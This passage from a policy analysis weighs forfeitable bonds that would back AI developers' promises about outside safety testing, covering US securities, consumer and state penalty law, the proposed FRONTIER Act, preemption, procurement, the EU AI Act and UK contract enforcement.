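| Limits on private suits | Does not apply | Federal objection does not apply | Unsettled | Rewards for informants, with officials bringing the case |

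### What securities and consumer law already punish

A false system card could already be expensive for a developer if investors relied on it. Federal law forbids misleading investors about anything important to their decision, and the rules are strictest when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors who buy in that offering can sue the company over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the usual legal protection for predictions does not apply. Anthropic has published a prospectus for its first public offering. If the prospectus misstated the company's testing and the shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue. A false statement about a harmless model might not move the share price, in which case they would recover little.

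Statements outside the offering documents can also lead to fraud claims. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a description of its security practices on its website. A judge dismissed most of the case the next year but let the fraud claim about the website proceed. A system card is much like that web page. However, the SEC ended the case in 2025, which shows that a public enforcer may drop a case it might have won.

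Consumer law has produced the closest thing to a forfeitable bond on a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order not to mislead users again. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and the company paid $5 billion in 2019. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so Facebook faced a serious financial penalty only once the order was in place. A bond would put a comparable sum at risk as soon as a company made its promise.

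State penalties can be large because courts may count each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. If a court counted 100,000 Californian readers of the false system card at the state's maximum of $2,500 each, the developer would owe $250 million. That is more than it gained, but the state would have to persuade the court to count each reader, and judges can set a lower penalty per violation.

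All these laws apply only to deception. A developer that announced on the day of release that evaluators had received only five days would have broken its promise but misled nobody about the breach. California's frontier AI law and the bond would both cover that breach, but investors and consumers would probably have no claim.

The bond could also make other lawsuits more likely. A developer that posts an $870 million bond on a statement would find it hard to tell a court that the statement was unimportant, and a published ruling that the system card was false would help investors' lawyers. The developer's potential losses would then exceed the bond, which strengthens deterrence but also gives its lawyers a reason to advise against posting one.

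### What the federal proposals contain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn many safety promises into legal duties. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. The auditor would have access to the company's records, and its pay could not depend on its findings. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, possibly including a minimum period for outside testing. In the report that accompanies a new model, a developer could not knowingly state something inaccurate or "convey a false impression" about subjects including the use of outside testers. Reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt.

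The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A false report left uncorrected for a year could cost the developer up to $365 million, slightly more than the $345 million needed to deter the breach when the chance of proving it is 60%. The developer would argue that it made the false statement only once, on the day it published the report. If a court agreed, the maximum would fall back to $1 million. Congress could settle the point by adding a sentence to the bill.

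The bill contains no bond, compulsory insurance or reward for informants. Its registration system would be the natural place to add a bond, because a large developer could not build or release a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. The penalty for operating unregistered would have to rise, because at the proposed $10,000 a day, a full year would cost $3.65 million, less than half the yearly fee for an $870 million letter of credit.

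Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, which would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit and omits the draft's whistleblower protections. Its prospects are uncertain because President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball.

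Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. Neither outlet mentions a bond or any other financial guarantee.

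The White House accord has deadlines but no penalties. By December 31, the six signatories are to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Stan. A bond could cover the promise to hire an auditor almost as it stands, because a signed contract would prove that the signatory had kept it, but it could not cover a promise to "aim" to hold a meeting. Nothing in the accord prevents a signatory from adding a bond, and an auditor already checking the signatory's records could confirm how many days evaluators had.

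### Who could require a bond?

A state such as California could be the first to require a bond from any large developer that releases a model there, since states may generally regulate what companies sell within their borders. The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent this, because it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and testing, or incident reports. A compulsory bond on outside testing would fall under that ban. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

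Voluntary bonds would probably survive the bill, because it leaves general laws in place, and those should include ordinary contract and trust law. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), when customers complained that the airline had cut the value of frequent-flyer miles they had already earned. Federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services, but the Court let the customers sue for breach of contract because the airline had made the promise itself. A state would have a good argument on the same ground for a law that only made voluntary bonds enforceable.

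States would also keep control over what they buy, so a state could refuse to buy models from a developer that had not posted a bond, provided that it was acting as a customer and not using its purchases to regulate the whole industry.

The federal government is a bigger customer. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make federal purchases depend on meeting safety requirements. Khan objects that this gate and the blueprint's other main requirements rely on prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. A bond on days of access would need fewer prerequisites than a severe-risk evaluation, because checking it only requires counting the days.

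Whether developers would accept it depends on how much business is at stake. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An honest developer would expect an $870 million cash bond to cost it about $61 million a year, which could easily wipe out its profit on a contract of that size. A rule covering every federal agency would give developers more reason to accept. Congress should authorise the forfeit by statute, because otherwise the dried-egg case would give the developer a good defence. The bond should also cover only models that the government buys, because the government cannot use its contracts to control what companies say about unrelated products.

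An opt-in scheme would offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for a bond. The SAFETY Act of 2002 does something similar for anti-terrorism technology: a company whose product the government approves must carry insurance, and if a terrorist attack leads to lawsuits, the company cannot owe more than that insurance covers. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits if they published certain documents about their models, but would not have required them to put up money. Duball notes that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus, so developers would probably value such protection.

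Joining voluntarily would also weaken most of the constitutional objections, because the developer could agree to the panel and the forfeit in return for a benefit it was free to refuse. Choosing that benefit is difficult. Protection from California's current fines is worth far less than $61 million a year. Protection from compensation claims might be worth that much, but it would reduce what injured people could recover. A reasonable compromise would limit punitive damages for companies that post a bond and keep their promises, but still let victims recover their losses.

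The European Union could already use Article 93 of the AI Act to make a developer's bond binding. If the European Commission opens talks with a developer about a serious risk from its model, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A developer could offer 20 days of outside testing backed by a bond. If it broke that commitment, it would probably face the Act's fines as well as the forfeit. The developer would have no right to a jury, but EU law requires penalties to be proportionate and restricts punishing anyone twice for the same conduct, so the Commission might have to subtract the forfeited amount from the fine. A single member state would have trouble requiring bonds on its own, because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU.

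Britain has no frontier AI law for a compulsory bond to enforce, but its courts may be the best place to test a voluntary bond. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could sign the contract itself, which would give it a clear interest in receiving the access it was promised. A 1999 law lets outsiders enforce a contract if its terms say so, so the contract could give a whistleblower who hadn't signed it the right to sue for the bounty.
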